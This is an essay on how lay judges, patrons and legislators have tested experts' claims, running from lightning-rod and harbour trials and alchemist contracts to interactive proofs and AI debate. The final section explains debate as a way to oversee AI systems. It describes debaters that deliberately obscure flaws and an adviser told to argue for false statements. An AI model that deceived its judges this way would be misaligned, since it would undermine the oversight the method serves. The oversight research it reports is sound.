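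Vissery appealed to the Council of Artois, the high court at Arras. Antoine-Joseph Buissart, an Arras lawyer who also studied physics, prepared the written case and wrote to natural philosophers across France, asking which buildings had rods. The Dijon Academy had already declared that Vissery's rod was properly made. Buissart wanted the Paris Academy's opinion too, but its secretary, the Marquis de Condorcet, answered that it usually waited for a court to ask. Condorcet suggested printing an argument signed by a lawyer and guided by physicists. The other side consulted Jean-Paul Marat, the future revolutionary, who was then writing about electricity.

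Buissart had a 25-year-old colleague, Maximilien Robespierre, argue the case over three days in May 1783. Vissery had dropped his claims against the neighbours, so the only opponent left was the king's advocate-general, Foacier de Ruzé. He doubted that lightning rods were much use, said this one was badly built, and asked the judges to consult an academy before deciding. He also objected that so much electricity could no more pass through a thin bar than a river could through a funnel.

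Robespierre replied that it hardly mattered whether he could conceive of such a thing if experience showed that it happened. He also addressed the death of Georg Richmann, a physicist in Russia killed by lightning during an experiment. Richmann had insulated his metal bar from the ground so that electricity would build up in it, while a lightning rod carries the electricity into the ground.

On 31 May the court allowed Vissery to put his rod back, but made him pay costs. He thanked Buissart for "four sous' worth of victory" and wished it had been more complete. When he restored the rod in July, people threw stones at his windows. In April 1784, less than three months before Vissery died, the court dismissed two townsmen's challenge to the ruling.

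### Facts or authority?

*The Lawyer and the Lightning Rod* (Riskin, 1999) argues that Robespierre won by persuading the judges that they need not defer to scientific experts and only had to consider the facts, which required no expertise. Robespierre did say something close to this, telling the judges that electrical experiments had become a familiar amusement and that they could decide the matter soundly without even a basic knowledge of physics.

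But he also listed the academies and governments that had approved of lightning rods, and told the judges that these were his experts. One of his reasons against consulting an academy was that the academies had already answered. This is hard to reconcile with his argument that the facts were enough, which would make the academies' approval unnecessary. If their approval did matter, the court had good reason to ask for an opinion itself instead of relying on those that one side's lawyer had collected.

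The judges could check some of what they heard. How Bernoulli died was an ordinary question of fact, and so was whether Richmann's bar had touched the ground. The record of buildings with rods was harder to assess, since a house can stand for years just because no lightning comes near it. A fair comparison needed similar buildings without rods in the same district. Even an excellent record for rods in general could not show that this one, with its tin pipe and hanging chain, was safely earthed. The court had the Dijon Academy's word on that, and it turned down the proposal to ask anyone else.

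Riskin describes Robespierre's argument well, but the court seems to have done less checking than Robespierre invited. It mostly deferred to authorities whose views a talented lawyer had presented as fact. Its decision was right, and the dispute had eliminated two bad objections to the rod. But no physicist challenged Robespierre's case in court, so a weakness in it could easily have gone unnoticed.

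### Folkes v Chadd

While Vissery waited for his appeal, English judges were arguing about whether a jury should hear an engineer's opinion. The harbour at Wells, in Norfolk, was silting up, and its commissioners blamed a bank that the landowner Sir John Turner had built in 1758 to turn salt marsh into farmland. They wanted to remove the bank because they thought it kept out water that would otherwise have scoured the channel. Turner's heirs, Sir Martin Browne Folkes and Robert Hales, fought them through five hearings, which Aizenman has reconstructed.

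| Date | Court | What happened | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 1781 | Norfolk jury | One engineer, Robert Mylne, testified for the landowners | Landowners |
| July 1782 | Norfolk jury | The judge told jurors to disregard John Smeaton's report | Commissioners |
| November 1782 | King's Bench | Lord Mansfield ruled that Smeaton's opinion was evidence | Landowners |
| August 1783 | Norfolk jury | New trial under Mansfield's ruling | Commissioners |
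| November 1783 | King's Bench | Mansfield refused a fourth trial | Commissioners |

Mylne theorized that the sea had been depositing sand and mud along the whole coast, too slowly for anyone to notice, and that Wells had no river to wash them away. After the first trial, both sides approached Smeaton, the most famous engineer in England. He offered to inspect the harbour for both and arbitrate the dispute. The commissioners seem to have declined because they expected a local jury to favour them. Smeaton therefore worked for the landowners, who had asked him first. He insisted on seeing the harbour before learning more of Mylne's views, and then agreed with them.

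At the second trial the judge, Henry Gould, excluded Smeaton's conclusions because witnesses were supposed to report what they had seen, not speculate about hidden causes. Mansfield overruled him, holding that the reasonings of men of science "can only be answered by men of science". Mansfield had the better argument, since nobody could have watched the bank choke the harbour. Under Gould's rule the jurors would have known little more than that the bank had been built and the harbour had deteriorated.

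Lawyers often treat *Folkes v Chadd* as the origin of the expert witness. Aizenman shows that hired experts were already common in patent trials, including the one over Liardet's stucco, and that Mansfield's ruling approved an existing practice. Mansfield knew that such witnesses might be dishonest and mentioned prosecution for perjury as a safeguard. This safeguard was weak, because it is very hard to prove that a witness does not hold the opinion he has been paid to give.

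The landowners lost the final trial anyway. By then the commissioners had their own engineers. Joseph Hodskinson wrote a report for them, and two others endorsed it in writing. Nobody can tell whether the jurors judged the engineering or just sided with the harbour. The jurors could have tested Mylne's theory without understanding it. If the whole coast was silting up by itself, nearby harbours without embankments should have been getting shallower too, and the pilots who used them would have known.

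Both sides in such cases soon learned to bring more experts. Arkwright called six witnesses in 1781 and eleven in February 1785, when expert testimony cost him more than £370. This rivalry can mislead a jury about how far experts agree. If 95 experts in 100 agree and five dissent, each side can still call one, and the jurors will think expert opinion is evenly divided.

### Learned Hand's objection

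In 1901 Learned Hand, a young Albany lawyer who later became one of the most admired judges in the United States, published *Historical and Practical Considerations Regarding Expert Testimony* in the Harvard Law Review. He described three ways courts had used experts. Some experts sat on the jury, as when cooks and fishmongers judged a man accused of selling bad food in fourteenth-century London. Others advised the court. More recently, experts had appeared as witnesses called by the two sides, which Hand considered an anomaly.

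Hand objected that a jury hears experts because it lacks the knowledge to reach a conclusion by itself, but needs that same knowledge to choose between experts who disagree. He proposed that a board of experts, or a single expert whom neither side had called, should advise the jury on the general truths that applied to the case. The jury would still decide the facts.

Ten years later, as a federal judge, Hand faced the problem in *Parke-Davis v. Mulford*, a dispute over a patent on purified adrenaline. With no jury, he had to decide the chemistry himself, and he largely upheld the patent. At the end of his opinion he complained that the law let a man without even the rudiments of chemistry rule on such questions, which he thought only a trained chemist could properly judge. He pointed out that German courts used technical judges.

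The importance of his objection depends on how often a judge gets a disputed point right. An opponent has a motive to attack true steps as well as false ones. Suppose a sound argument has ten steps open to attack and fails if the judge rejects any of them. A judge who is right 95% of the time on each step will uphold the argument about 60% of the time (0.95¹⁰), while one who is right 60% of the time will uphold it only 0.6% of the time. Real judges forgive a few lost points, but a judge who is only slightly better than a coin toss can easily reject a true claim if the contest is long enough.

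Hand was too pessimistic about cases where the dispute is about something ordinary, such as a missing weight or the cause of Bernoulli's death. His objection is strongest where answering one question about chemistry raises another. Jurors in such cases tend to rely on whichever expert seems more credible, as Lord Loughborough told the jury to do with Arkwright's five builders. Saks (2023) calls this "more of an illusion than a solution". An honest expert can still be wrong, and experts can easily learn to sound confident.

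### Experiments with jurors

In *Daubert v. Merrell Dow* (1993), the US Supreme Court made federal trial judges responsible for keeping out unreliable scientific evidence. It relied on cross-examination and opposing experts to expose weaknesses in the evidence judges admitted. Psychologists have since tested whether these safeguards work, usually by giving people versions of the same trial that differ only in the quality of the science.

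Without help, jurors are poor at spotting flaws in scientific evidence. In 2009 Bradley McAuliff, Margaret Kovera and Gabriel Nunez gave 248 people eligible for jury service a written account of a child abuse case in which a defence expert described his experiment on witnesses' memory. In some versions the experiment was sound. In others it had no control group, had a confound (another difference between the groups that might explain the result), or could have been influenced by the experimenter's expectations. Readers rated the sound experiment above the one with no control group, but not above the other two.

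An opposing expert should have been able to point out such flaws. Levett and Kovera tested this in *The effectiveness of opposing expert witnesses for educating jurors* (2008), using the written transcript of a criminal trial. They varied the quality of the defence expert's research. The prosecution had either no expert, an expert who gave standard opposing testimony, or one who discussed the methods behind the defence research.

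The opposing expert made jurors more sceptical of all expert testimony, but no better at noticing the flaws. Jurors also convicted more often when the prosecution had an expert, whether or not that expert discussed the other side's methods. This kind of contest reduced false acceptance by increasing false rejection, so a defendant with good research would have suffered along with one relying on bad research. The jurors read a transcript, which is much less than sitting through a trial, but explaining a flaw in writing is fairly easy, so the failure is still worrying.

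Levett, in *Evaluating and improving the opposing expert safeguard against junk science*, ran three more studies to find out why the safeguard failed. She noted that people can be trained to judge research better, so poor results with one kind of testimony do not show that jurors are incapable. Angela Jones and Kovera supported this in 2015, when they found that an opposing expert helped jurors distinguish good research from bad if a visual aid accompanied the testimony.

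Cross-examination depends on the lawyer as well as the jury, because a lawyer who cannot see a flaw cannot ask about it. Austin therefore studied both in *Evaluating the Influence of Daubert's Cross-Examination Safeguard on Attorneys' and Jurors' Judgments*. In a 2015 paper, she and Kovera reported that cross-examination could teach jurors about a missing control group, but this was also the one flaw that McAuliff's readers had noticed without help. Cross-examination may work best on mistakes that jurors can almost notice on their own.

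Jurors who cannot follow the evidence rely on other cues. In a 1996 experiment by Joel Cooper, Elizabeth Bennett and Holly Sukel, mock jurors watched a case about whether industrial chemicals had made a worker ill. When the expert spoke simply, they relied mainly on what he said. When his testimony was highly complex, they found him more persuasive if he had better credentials. An expert with strong credentials and a weak case therefore has a reason to make his testimony hard to follow. A judge can reduce this advantage by making both sides explain the disputed point in plain language.

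### Experts chosen by the court

A rule of evidence lets American federal judges appoint an expert who works for neither side, which is roughly what Hand wanted. Joe Cecil and Thomas Willging of the Federal Judicial Center, the courts' research body, surveyed the judges in the early 1990s and found that only about one in five had ever done so. Many judges were reluctant to interfere with the contest between the parties.

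A court-appointed expert has no client to please, and a view that 95 experts share no longer appears evenly matched with its opposite. But the appointed expert can easily end up deciding the case. When Cecil and Willging asked judges whether the outcome had been consistent with the appointed expert's advice, only two of 58 said that it had not. The experts may have been right every time, or the judges may have deferred to them, and the survey cannot separate these explanations.

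In Newman's case, the court's special master had no stake in the machine but wrongly backed it. The Patent Office's continued opposition helped bring about the tests that proved him wrong. A judge who appoints an expert should therefore let both sides question him, and should ask him what observation would change his mind.

It is also hard to know who should choose the expert. A judge who cannot tell which of two chemists is right will struggle to pick a third, although he can exclude people with a stake in the result. If he leaves the choice to a learned society, he will probably get its majority view, as the Board of Ordnance did with pointed rods. If both sides must agree on the expert, they may reject everyone who has published an opinion, often the people who know the subject best. Smeaton was a rare expert whom both sides wanted, but even then the commissioners preferred to risk a jury's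 verdict.

In 1996 the federal judge Sam Pointer appointed four scientists from different fields to review the evidence in the lawsuits over silicone breast implants. He chose them from names suggested by another group of academics, and lawyers for both sides could question them. The plaintiffs' lawyers later discovered that one of the four had financial dealings with an implant manufacturer while serving on the panel. Pointer refused to throw out the panel's report, which found no good evidence that implants caused connective tissue diseases. A separate committee of the Institute of Medicine reached the same conclusion in 1999.

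## Payment on results, trial grants and punishment

A court usually hears from a claimant after he has made his claim, but a patron who has not yet paid can deter frauds beforehand by offering terms they would not want to accept. An alchemist who knows he can't make gold has little reason to come if he will be paid only when he delivers it. Parliament's longitude rewards deterred frauds in the same way.

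Honest inventors need money to live on while they work, and payment only on results doesn't provide it. John Harrison had received £4,000 in grants before his fourth timekeeper went to sea. But frauds also want advances. German princes who hired alchemists in the late sixteenth century often paid them in advance despite this risk, and tried to protect themselves with contracts, supervision and the gallows.

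### The alchemists' contracts

Much of what historians know about these deals comes from Nummedal (2007), who drew on contracts, trial records and laboratory inventories for *Alchemy and Authority in the Holy Roman Empire*. No guild or university certified alchemists, so a prince could not ask to see a qualification. In the talk *Contracting the philosopher's stone*, Nummedal (2008) noted that patrons had few obvious ways to tell whether someone was a fraud. They used a kind of agreement they already knew. Dym (2010), in *Toward a Social History of Alchemy*, stresses how closely the alchemists' contracts resembled those for mining and smelting, which the same princes also funded.

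In 1596 Georg Honauer, aged about 24 and using a false title, told Duke Friedrich I of Württemberg that he could get 800 ducats' worth of gold from 100 pounds of iron. According to The Public Domain Review's *The Gilded Gallows of Georg Honauer (1597)*, the duke asked for a small demonstration, and his mining adviser found the gold at least as good as a ducat's. Friedrich then ordered 200,000 ducats. Honauer said he didn't have enough chemicals for that, and they agreed on 36,000 ducats a month. The duke had nearly two tons of iron hauled more than 150 miles to Stuttgart. Even at the yield Honauer claimed, that was too little iron to produce the first month's gold.

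Honauer ran away. Friedrich still believed he had seen iron turn into gold, so he had his court painter make wanted posters and got Honauer back to try again. When that failed too, he had the iron made into a gilded thirty-foot gallows and hanged Honauer from it in April 1597.

The demonstration had helped Honauer, but the monthly target quickly exposed him. A fraud can afford to slip a few coins' worth of gold into a crucible, but not 36,000 ducats. Friedrich's mistake was to pay for the laboratory, the iron and the chemicals before he had seen any large output. He could have given Honauer 100 pounds of iron and let him keep half of any gold he produced. If the claim was true, Honauer's share would have been 400 ducats, enough to buy plenty more iron. If it was false and Honauer added 100 ducats' worth of his own gold, he would have got back only 50. A fraud would lose money on every batch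 under these terms, as long as the patron never paid him an advance, even after a few good batches.

### Supervised laboratories

Friedrich did take care over how his laboratory was run. *Alchemie und Alchemisten am Hof Herzog Friedrichs I. von Württemberg* (Hofacker, 2000) describes the rules the duke wrote in 1595 for the laboratory in his Stuttgart pleasure garden. An inspector, at first the theologian Lukas Osiander, made sure the staff did the work the duke set and did not waste materials or use them for anything else. Two clerks looked after the stores and the cash box, and the workers got their wages weekly.

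Weekly wages limited how much anyone could run off with. The duke lost far more on the gold-makers he recruited from abroad on better terms. Some took large advances and never arrived, and others left on business and did not come back. One disappeared with silver coin worth 11,000 gulden that he was supposed to turn into gold. He later wrote from France to thank the duke for his hospitality, claimed the money as a consulting fee and enclosed a receipt.

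A supervisor can stop theft and make it harder to smuggle gold into the pot, but he can't tell from watching whether the process will ever work. Weyer's *Die Gesprächspartner und Mitarbeiter Graf Wolfgangs II. von Hohenlohe* mentions a Sicilian named Stephanus Michelinus, who worked at Ansbach in 1596 and 1597 while the court physician, Johann Hiller, supervised him. After nine months without success Michelinus fled, and the authorities caught and charged him. Hiller was also his collaborator and probably had his own hopes for the work. A stopping date fixed at the start would have been a useful check on both men.

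### Sömmering and Zieglerin

Philipp Sömmering, a former schoolmaster and Lutheran pastor, worked as an alchemist for Duke Julius of Braunschweig-Wolfenbüttel. In August 1573 he gave the duke a reading list. Nummedal quotes his advice to learn the secret from trustworthy books rather than from "the fraudulent processes of vagabonds". Warning a patron about frauds takes little effort, and a fraud has at least as much reason to do it as an honest man.

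His colleague Anna Zieglerin had taught herself alchemy. She gave Julius a booklet of recipes for a golden oil called lion's blood, which she said would bring him large profits. According to Räisänen-Schröder's (2023) review of Nummedal's later book *Anna Zieglerin and the Lion's Blood*, Zieglerin compared herself to the Virgin Mary and believed she would use the oil to bring new life into the world. The duke's wife, Hedwig, fiercely distrusted her.

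In the summer of 1574 Julius began criminal proceedings against Sömmering, Zieglerin and her husband, Heinrich Schombach. According to Niedersächsische Bibliographie's *Ziegler, Anne Marie von*, the couple tried to escape, were captured, and confessed under torture. The charges included sorcery, political scheming and murder as well as fraud. All three were executed in Wolfenbüttel in February 1575.

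The trial did not establish whether Zieglerin had meant to deceive anyone. A sincere alchemist would probably have confessed under torture too, and would have had as much reason to flee once the duke turned against her. She may well have lied about some things, such as her noble birth, while believing in the oil. The other charges make it even harder to say why she was executed. The duke learned that he had no gold, but he could have learned that by withholding further payment and waiting for a delivery date.

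### When fraud pays

Princes hoped that executing swindlers would deter others. Suppose a swindler gains *G* if he gets away with it and loses *L* if he is caught, and the chance of being caught is *p*. Leaving conscience aside, fraud is worth the risk if (1 − *p*)*G* is greater than *pL*. If *G* is 1,000 and *L* is 10,000, a 5% chance of being caught gives an expected gain of 950 and an expected loss of 500, so fraud is worth the risk. At 10%, the expected gain is 900 and the expected loss is 1,000, so it isn't. The two are equal when *p* is *G*/(*G* + *L*), which is about 9% here.

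A patron can therefore deter frauds by catching more of them or by punishing them more severely. Harsher punishment looked cheaper, though Honauer's gallows still cost 3,000 gulden, according to the online catalogue museum-digital. Friedrich had the execution advertised with printed sheets as a warning to others. The warning clearly did not deter everyone, since he went on hanging gold-makers until 1606, but nobody knows how many it did deter.

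Nobody knows *p* either. Dym reports that Nummedal found some eleven cases of alchemical fraud in four principalities between 1575 and 1606. A fraudster working out the risk would also have needed to know how many others had got away, like the man with the 11,000 gulden.

The condition assumes that the claimant knows he is a fraud. Someone who sincerely expects to succeed thinks he has almost no chance of being punished, so *pL* is close to zero for him however large *L* is. Some people were sincere. Elector August of Saxony, who had professional assayers at his court, wrote in 1578 that he could turn eight ounces of silver into six ounces of pure gold in six days. He was a ruling prince with no patron to impress, so he almost certainly believed it. Weyer adds that August punished fraudulent alchemists severely. A patron who is sure that gold-making works can easily blame fraud when an alchemist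 fails.

Some courts did not separate failure from deceit. The Public Domain Review notes that people called unsuccessful alchemists *Betrüger*, or cheats, whether or not they had meant to deceive. Hofacker says that Friedrich had five of his gold-makers condemned to death in legally very dubious trials. Princes had also staked their own credit on these projects, as Popper (2009) points out in a review of Nummedal's 2007 book. This may have made failure harder to forgive.

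If a patron treats every failure as fraud, an honest claimant who fails faces the same penalty as a dishonest one. The table uses the same gain and loss as before and shows which claimants would still come forward.

| Claimant | Chance of punishment, in his own view | Expected gain | Expected loss | Does he come? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fraud with a good escape plan | 5% | 950 | 500 | Yes |
| Fraud with a poor escape plan | 10% | 900 | 1,000 | No |
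| Honest inventor, realistic about failure | 20% | 800 | 2,000 | No |
| Sincere believer, almost certain of success | 1% | 990 | 100 | Yes |

The penalty deters clumsy frauds, but it also deters the inventor the patron most wants, someone who has an 80% chance of success and knows it. The people who still come are either skilled at running away or badly overconfident. Deterring capable inventors did the princes no harm in gold-making, because no alchemist could make gold, but it would matter a great deal in a field where some claims are true.

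In a text reprinted by German History Intersections, an early modern critic of court laboratories wrote that a true master would never reveal the art to a prince without first studying the prince's character at length. Such caution would be sensible in a genuine master, but it was also a convenient explanation for why no prince had ever met one.

A contract can reduce the harm by specifying what happens after an honest failure. In 1600 Friedrich bought a house at Kirchheim and employed three alchemists there in turn. According to Kirchheim Palace's *Searching for Gold in Kirchheim*, the first, Heinrich Nüscheler, hid real gold in his tincture, and Friedrich had him hanged. The second, Alexander Stocker, also made no gold, but he escaped a death sentence by pointing out that his contract did not guarantee success. The third, Hans Heinrich von Mühlenfels, produced nothing satisfactory in two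 years, confessed to fraud under torture and was hanged.

Stocker's terms let a patron punish deceit without punishing failure. Gold hidden in a tincture is good evidence of deceit, but two years without results are evidence only of failure. Because the terms don't keep out people who can't do the work, they are safe for the patron only if the pay is low and stops on an agreed date.

Losing money to a fraud did not necessarily make people doubt alchemy. Abraham Greyß lost 1,000 thalers to one and asked the emperor for legal help. In 1602 he wrote to a prince's mining adviser to recommend another man, whose powder was supposed to yield four times its weight in gold (Bartl and Hollweg 2025, *Ein Goldmacherbrief an den Fürstlich Brandenburgischen Bergrat*).

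### Böttger and the porcelain

Johann Friedrich Böttger is the usual counterexample to this waste. In 1701, as a nineteen-year-old apothecary's apprentice in Berlin, he convinced several people that he had turned silver coins into gold. The king of Prussia wanted him, so he fled to Saxony, where the elector, Augustus the Strong, locked him up and told him to make gold. Böttger escaped to Austria in 1703, but Augustus's men brought him back.

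Augustus put Böttger under Ehrenfried Walther von Tschirnhaus, a mathematician who had spent years melting minerals with large burning lenses and was trying to make porcelain. Europeans were paying enormous sums for Chinese and Japanese porcelain, and nobody in Europe knew how to make the hard white kind. Augustus also supplied a mining expert and experienced furnace workers from Freiberg. A laboratory note of January 1708 lists seven mixtures, one of plain clay and six of clay and alabaster in different proportions. After five hours in the kiln, three were white and translucent. Tschirnhaus died that October. The next March Böttger told Augustus that he could make porcelain, and in 1710 the elector opened a factory at Meissen, which is still in business. Böttger stayed a captive until 1714 and died five years later, having never made any gold.

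Augustus deserves credit for giving a dubious claimant a competent supervisor, letting the work turn to something that might succeed, and paying for years of systematic trials. Porcelain also suited a patron who knew no chemistry, because he could compare a Meissen cup with a Chinese one side by side.

Locking Böttger up is much harder to defend. It kept him from disappearing with an advance or selling the recipe elsewhere, but there is no good reason to think fear helped him find it. Tschirnhaus was free and had started on the problem years earlier, and historians still argue about how much of the discovery was his. The threat also made Böttger less truthful, since a prisoner whose life depends on his promise to make gold can hardly admit he doesn't know how.

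Böttger is famous because he succeeded, so his case is weak evidence of how often the method works. Friedrich of Württemberg also gave his chemists practical jobs, including analysing ores, improving the production of saltpetre for gunpowder, and making turpentine. Hofacker reports that no one has ever found the rich silver they expected near Urach, and that the saltpetre experts disappointed the duke. A prince who wanted porcelain or saltpetre would have done better to hire people like Tschirnhaus for that purpose from the start.

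### The Admiralty and Ronalds

In the summer of 1816 Francis Ronalds, a London merchant's son, strung eight miles of iron wire back and forth across his garden in Hammersmith and sent signals through it with static electricity. Synchronized clockwork dials at each end showed the letters of the alphabet in turn. When the right letter appeared, the sender discharged the wire, and two small balls at the far end fell together, signalling the receiver to read his dial.

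Ronalds offered the telegraph to the Admiralty in July and asked to demonstrate it. Although nobody from the Admiralty had gone to see the wire, its secretary, John Barrow, replied on 5 August that "telegraphs of any kind are now wholly unnecessary" and that the Admiralty would adopt no telegraph other than the one in use.

Barrow said that the navy did not need the invention, not that it would fail, and he was qualified to judge what the navy needed. The war with France was over, and the Admiralty already had a semaphore, a chain of hilltop stations that passed messages by moving arms. But semaphores were useless at night and in fog, and Barrow could not know how much better Ronalds's telegraph was without going to see it, which would have taken an afternoon.

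It is less clear whether the Admiralty could have used the telegraph it turned away. Ronalds's design relied on static electricity, which leaks badly in damp air, and a line from London to Portsmouth would have had to cover about 70 miles. The electric telegraphs that railways began to use some twenty years later ran on batteries. The Admiralty could have left a few miles of wire up through an English winter to see whether Ronalds could overcome the damp, and stopped there if he could not.

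### Congress and Morse's trial line

Samuel Morse asked Congress for $30,000 to build a trial telegraph line. He had shown the telegraph to members in 1838 without getting the money, and in December 1842 he ran wires between two committee rooms in the Capitol. Some congressmen still thought it was a joke. When the House debated the bill in February 1843, Cave Johnson of Tennessee proposed spending half the money on experiments in mesmerism. Another member wanted to include the Millerites, who were expecting the Second Coming. When someone asked the chairman to rule the mesmerism amendment out of order, he answered that it would take a scientific analysis to determine how far the magnetism of mesmerism resembled that of the telegraph.

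He was probably joking too, but most of the House could not have made that analysis. Mesmerism and the telegraph both involved an invisible influence acting at a distance, and both had respectable supporters. The House rejected the amendment and passed the bill by 89 votes to 83. The Senate passed it on the last day of the session.

The grant did not require anyone to settle the theory. Morse had to connect Washington and Baltimore, about 40 miles apart, and if he failed the government would lose only $30,000. He nearly did fail, because he first put the wires underground in lead pipe and had spent most of the money before he found that the insulation was bad. He then hung the wires on poles.

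On 1 May 1844, the Whig party met in Baltimore to choose its candidates. Morse's telegraph line from Washington had not yet reached the city, so his assistant, Alfred Vail, waited where the wire ended, got the news from a passing train and telegraphed it to Washington, where it arrived more than an hour before the train. Henry Clay's nomination for president was easy to guess, but very few people would have guessed his running mate, Theodore Frelinghuysen. When the train's passengers confirmed both names, people in Washington had good evidence that the telegraph worked, without having to understand electromagnets or trust Morse.

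A congressman who thinks an inventor is almost certainly wrong can still be right to vote for a trial like this. Suppose a national network would cost $1 million and be worth $5 million if the telegraph works, and he thinks there is a 5% chance that it does. Building the network at once would lose $750,000 on average. If Congress first spends $30,000 on a trial, and builds only if the trial succeeds, it gains $170,000 on average, assuming that a sound telegraph always passes and a worthless one never does. Without a trial, he should vote for the network only if he thinks the chance is above 20%, but any chance above 0.75% is enough to justify the trial.

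In this example, the trial is worth its cost only if worthless schemes pass it less than about 18% of the time. Honauer's demonstration was cheap, but a fraud could pass it with a little borrowed gold, so Friedrich would have been better off without it. A trial has to be too large for the claimant to afford to fake, but small enough that the patron can afford to lose the money. Morse's line met both conditions, and it was long enough to expose the bad insulation, a fault that did not show in the wires between two committee rooms.

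Congress had paid for a test of whether the telegraph worked, which did not show whether it would make money. Cave Johnson became postmaster general in 1845 and took charge of the line, which earned much less than it cost to run. He doubted that the telegraph could ever cover its expenses, but he thought it too powerful to leave in private hands. Congress declined to buy Morse's rights, and by 1850 private companies had put up about 12,000 miles of wire.

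## Checking methods for AI that do not need full understanding

Passengers arriving by train confirmed the news that Morse's telegraph had already brought to Washington, but a judge often has no second source to check an answer against. In 1985 computer scientists began to study what a weak checker can learn by asking questions. In *Trading Group Theory for Randomness*, Babai (1985) described a game between King Arthur and the wizard Merlin, who can solve any problem. Arthur has little time but can toss coins. He recognises Merlin's abilities but does not trust him (Babai and Moran, 1988).

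Arthur's questioning counts as an interactive proof if Merlin can convince him of a true claim more than two thirds of the time, but of a false one no more than a third of the time, whatever Merlin says. Arthur can then repeat the game and go by the majority, so that he rejects true claims and accepts false ones as rarely as he likes. Shafi Goldwasser, Silvio Micali and Charles Rackoff published a similar system the same year, except that their checker hides his coin tosses.

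### A blind test for graphs

Oded Goldreich, Micali and Avi Wigderson used hidden coin flips to test a claim about graphs. A graph is a set of dots, some of them joined by lines. Two graphs are the same, or isomorphic, if renaming the dots of one produces the other. A hexagon and a pair of separate triangles are different, even though both have six dots and every dot is joined to two others. With thousands of dots, it can be very hard to tell whether two graphs are the same. Someone can prove that they are by writing down the renaming, but in the 1980s nobody knew of a similarly short proof that two graphs are different.

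Suppose Merlin says that two large graphs are different. Arthur secretly tosses a coin to pick one and renames its dots at random. He shows Merlin only the shuffled graph and asks which original it came from. If the graphs are different, Merlin can compare the shuffled graph with both and always answer correctly. A hexagon, for example, remains a single loop however Arthur renames its dots. If the graphs are the same, every shuffled version is equally likely whichever one Arthur picked, so Merlin can only guess. By the guessing formula for blind tests, his chance of passing 20 rounds is about one in a million.

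Arthur tosses a coin to choose one of two graphs, and Merlin has to say which one he chose. Arthur can mark the answer because he made the choice himself, although he could not have told the graphs apart. As in any blind test, Merlin must not see the coin. Mochán and Ramírez-Solís gave the GT200 detector the same kind of test, using pills and boxes.

In 1986 Goldwasser and Michael Sipser showed how to replace any test in which Arthur hides his coin tosses with one in which Merlin sees them all. For graphs, the replacement relies on counting. After a correction for symmetry, two different graphs have twice as many shuffled versions between them as two identical ones. Arthur sets random conditions that a version must meet, and Merlin is much more likely to find one if the graphs are different, because he has twice as many versions to choose from.

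A written record of Merlin's correct answers would not convince anyone else, because Arthur could have given him the answers or made up the record. Babai and Moran note that this kind of proof is hard to pass on, since the checker has to toss the coins himself. Readers of Landgrave Karl's certificate for Bessler's wheel had a similar difficulty.

In 1992 Adi Shamir proved that a checker like Arthur can verify the answer to any problem that a computer could solve with a reasonable amount of memory, however long it took. But the checker needs an exact description of the whole computation, and no such description exists if one step is asking a person whether a summary is fair.

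### Debate between two AI systems

Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed debate in 2018. Two AI systems defend opposite answers before a judge, who may be a person or a weaker AI. Each system looks for the other's mistakes, as rival experts do in court.

Suppose two systems disagree about the result of a calculation with a million steps, too many for the judge to repeat. The judge asks each system for its intermediate result after 500,000 steps. If the results match, the disagreement arises in the second half; otherwise, it arises in the first. After 20 such questions, the systems disagree about a single step, which the judge checks. If either system has been honest throughout, the judge reaches the right answer. The disputed step could be a human judgment, such as whether a contract clause is fair, as long as the judge can answer it.

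According to *How to Avoid Debate* (Chen, Kalai and Xi, 2026), debate assumes that the two systems have suitable incentives and equal ability, and that one of them is truthful. Irving and his colleagues hoped that lying would be harder than refuting a lie. Two copies of one AI system are more evenly matched than Richard Arkwright and a small mill owner were, but the copies may share a false belief, and then neither will challenge it.

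Arguments in words are harder to break into parts than calculations. An honest debater may know that a conclusion is false without being able to say which of a hundred plausible steps is wrong. Researchers call this the obfuscated arguments problem, and a dishonest debater could cause it deliberately.

### What the experiments found

*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) summarises early tests of debate with language models, which gave mixed results. In 2024 Akbir Khan and colleagues asked judges about a text that only the debaters could read, and debate helped. The same year, Zachary Kenton and colleagues gave judges all the relevant information in tasks that included mathematics, coding and logic, and found much smaller benefits. Some of the gain in Khan's study therefore probably came from debaters quoting evidence the judges had not seen.

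Elasky and colleagues also gave their judges the whole problem. One AI system answered a programming question or a visual puzzle, a critic agreed or disagreed with the answer, and a weaker judge decided whether it was correct. They compared this judge with one who heard only the first system defend its answer. The last column of the table uses a 100-point score that gives equal weight to recognising correct and incorrect answers.

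| Task | Debater, and share it solves alone | Judge, and share it solves alone | Gain from debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code | Qwen3.5-122B, 73.7% | Qwen3.5-35B, 65.2% | 14.0 points |
| Code | gpt-oss-120B, 67.7% | gpt-oss-20B, 59.0% | 1.4 points |
| Code | Qwen3.5-35B, 65.2% | Qwen3-4B, 52.0% | −0.2 points |
| Puzzles | Gemini 3.1 Pro, 62.5% | Gemini 3 Flash, 12.5% | 14.0 points |
| Puzzles | Opus 4.6, 60.5% | Opus 4.5, 28.8% | 15.7 points |

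The gap in problem-solving ability does not predict these gains. Qwen3.5-35B and gpt-oss-20B were both about nine percentage points behind their debaters, but only Qwen3.5-35B clearly benefited. Debate helped when the critic was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones and the judge checked the critic's objections. In the two pairings where debate failed, the judges checked much less once a critic had spoken, and they treated the objection as testimony. Five pairings are too few to establish a rule, and objections are unusually easy to check in code and puzzles.

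In the pairings where debate worked, judges accepted wrong answers 7 to 10 percentage points less often and rejected right ones about as often as before. This is a better result than opposing experts achieved with mock jurors, who became more sceptical of good and bad research alike. Letting the two systems answer each other's arguments did not measurably improve the results.

The best recent evidence on human judges comes from Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*. They recruited 507 people for five experiments on little-known scientific and technological developments. About half the participants in each experiment began with a mistaken view of the subject. In the basic version, people chose between two statements, read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, and chose again. Their accuracy rose from 41.3%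 to 57.6%. Another group questioned a single AI adviser that argued, as instructed, for either a true or a false statement. That group's accuracy went from 51.3% to 48.8%.

Carro and colleagues' result is weaker evidence than it appears for their conclusion that debate can correct human judges. The percentages are consistent with 38 correct answers from 92 people before the debate and 53 after, and 92 people guessing at random would get at least 53 right about 9% of the time. The group also started below 50%, so a debate that confused everyone into guessing would have raised its score too. Even if the improvement is real, the judges were still wrong more than 40% of the time after the debate, which is too often to rely on them for important decisions.

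When the researchers combined several people's separate verdicts and gave more weight to confident ones, accuracy reached 65.3%. In groups that discussed the debate after reading it, accuracy stayed at about 62% or 63%.

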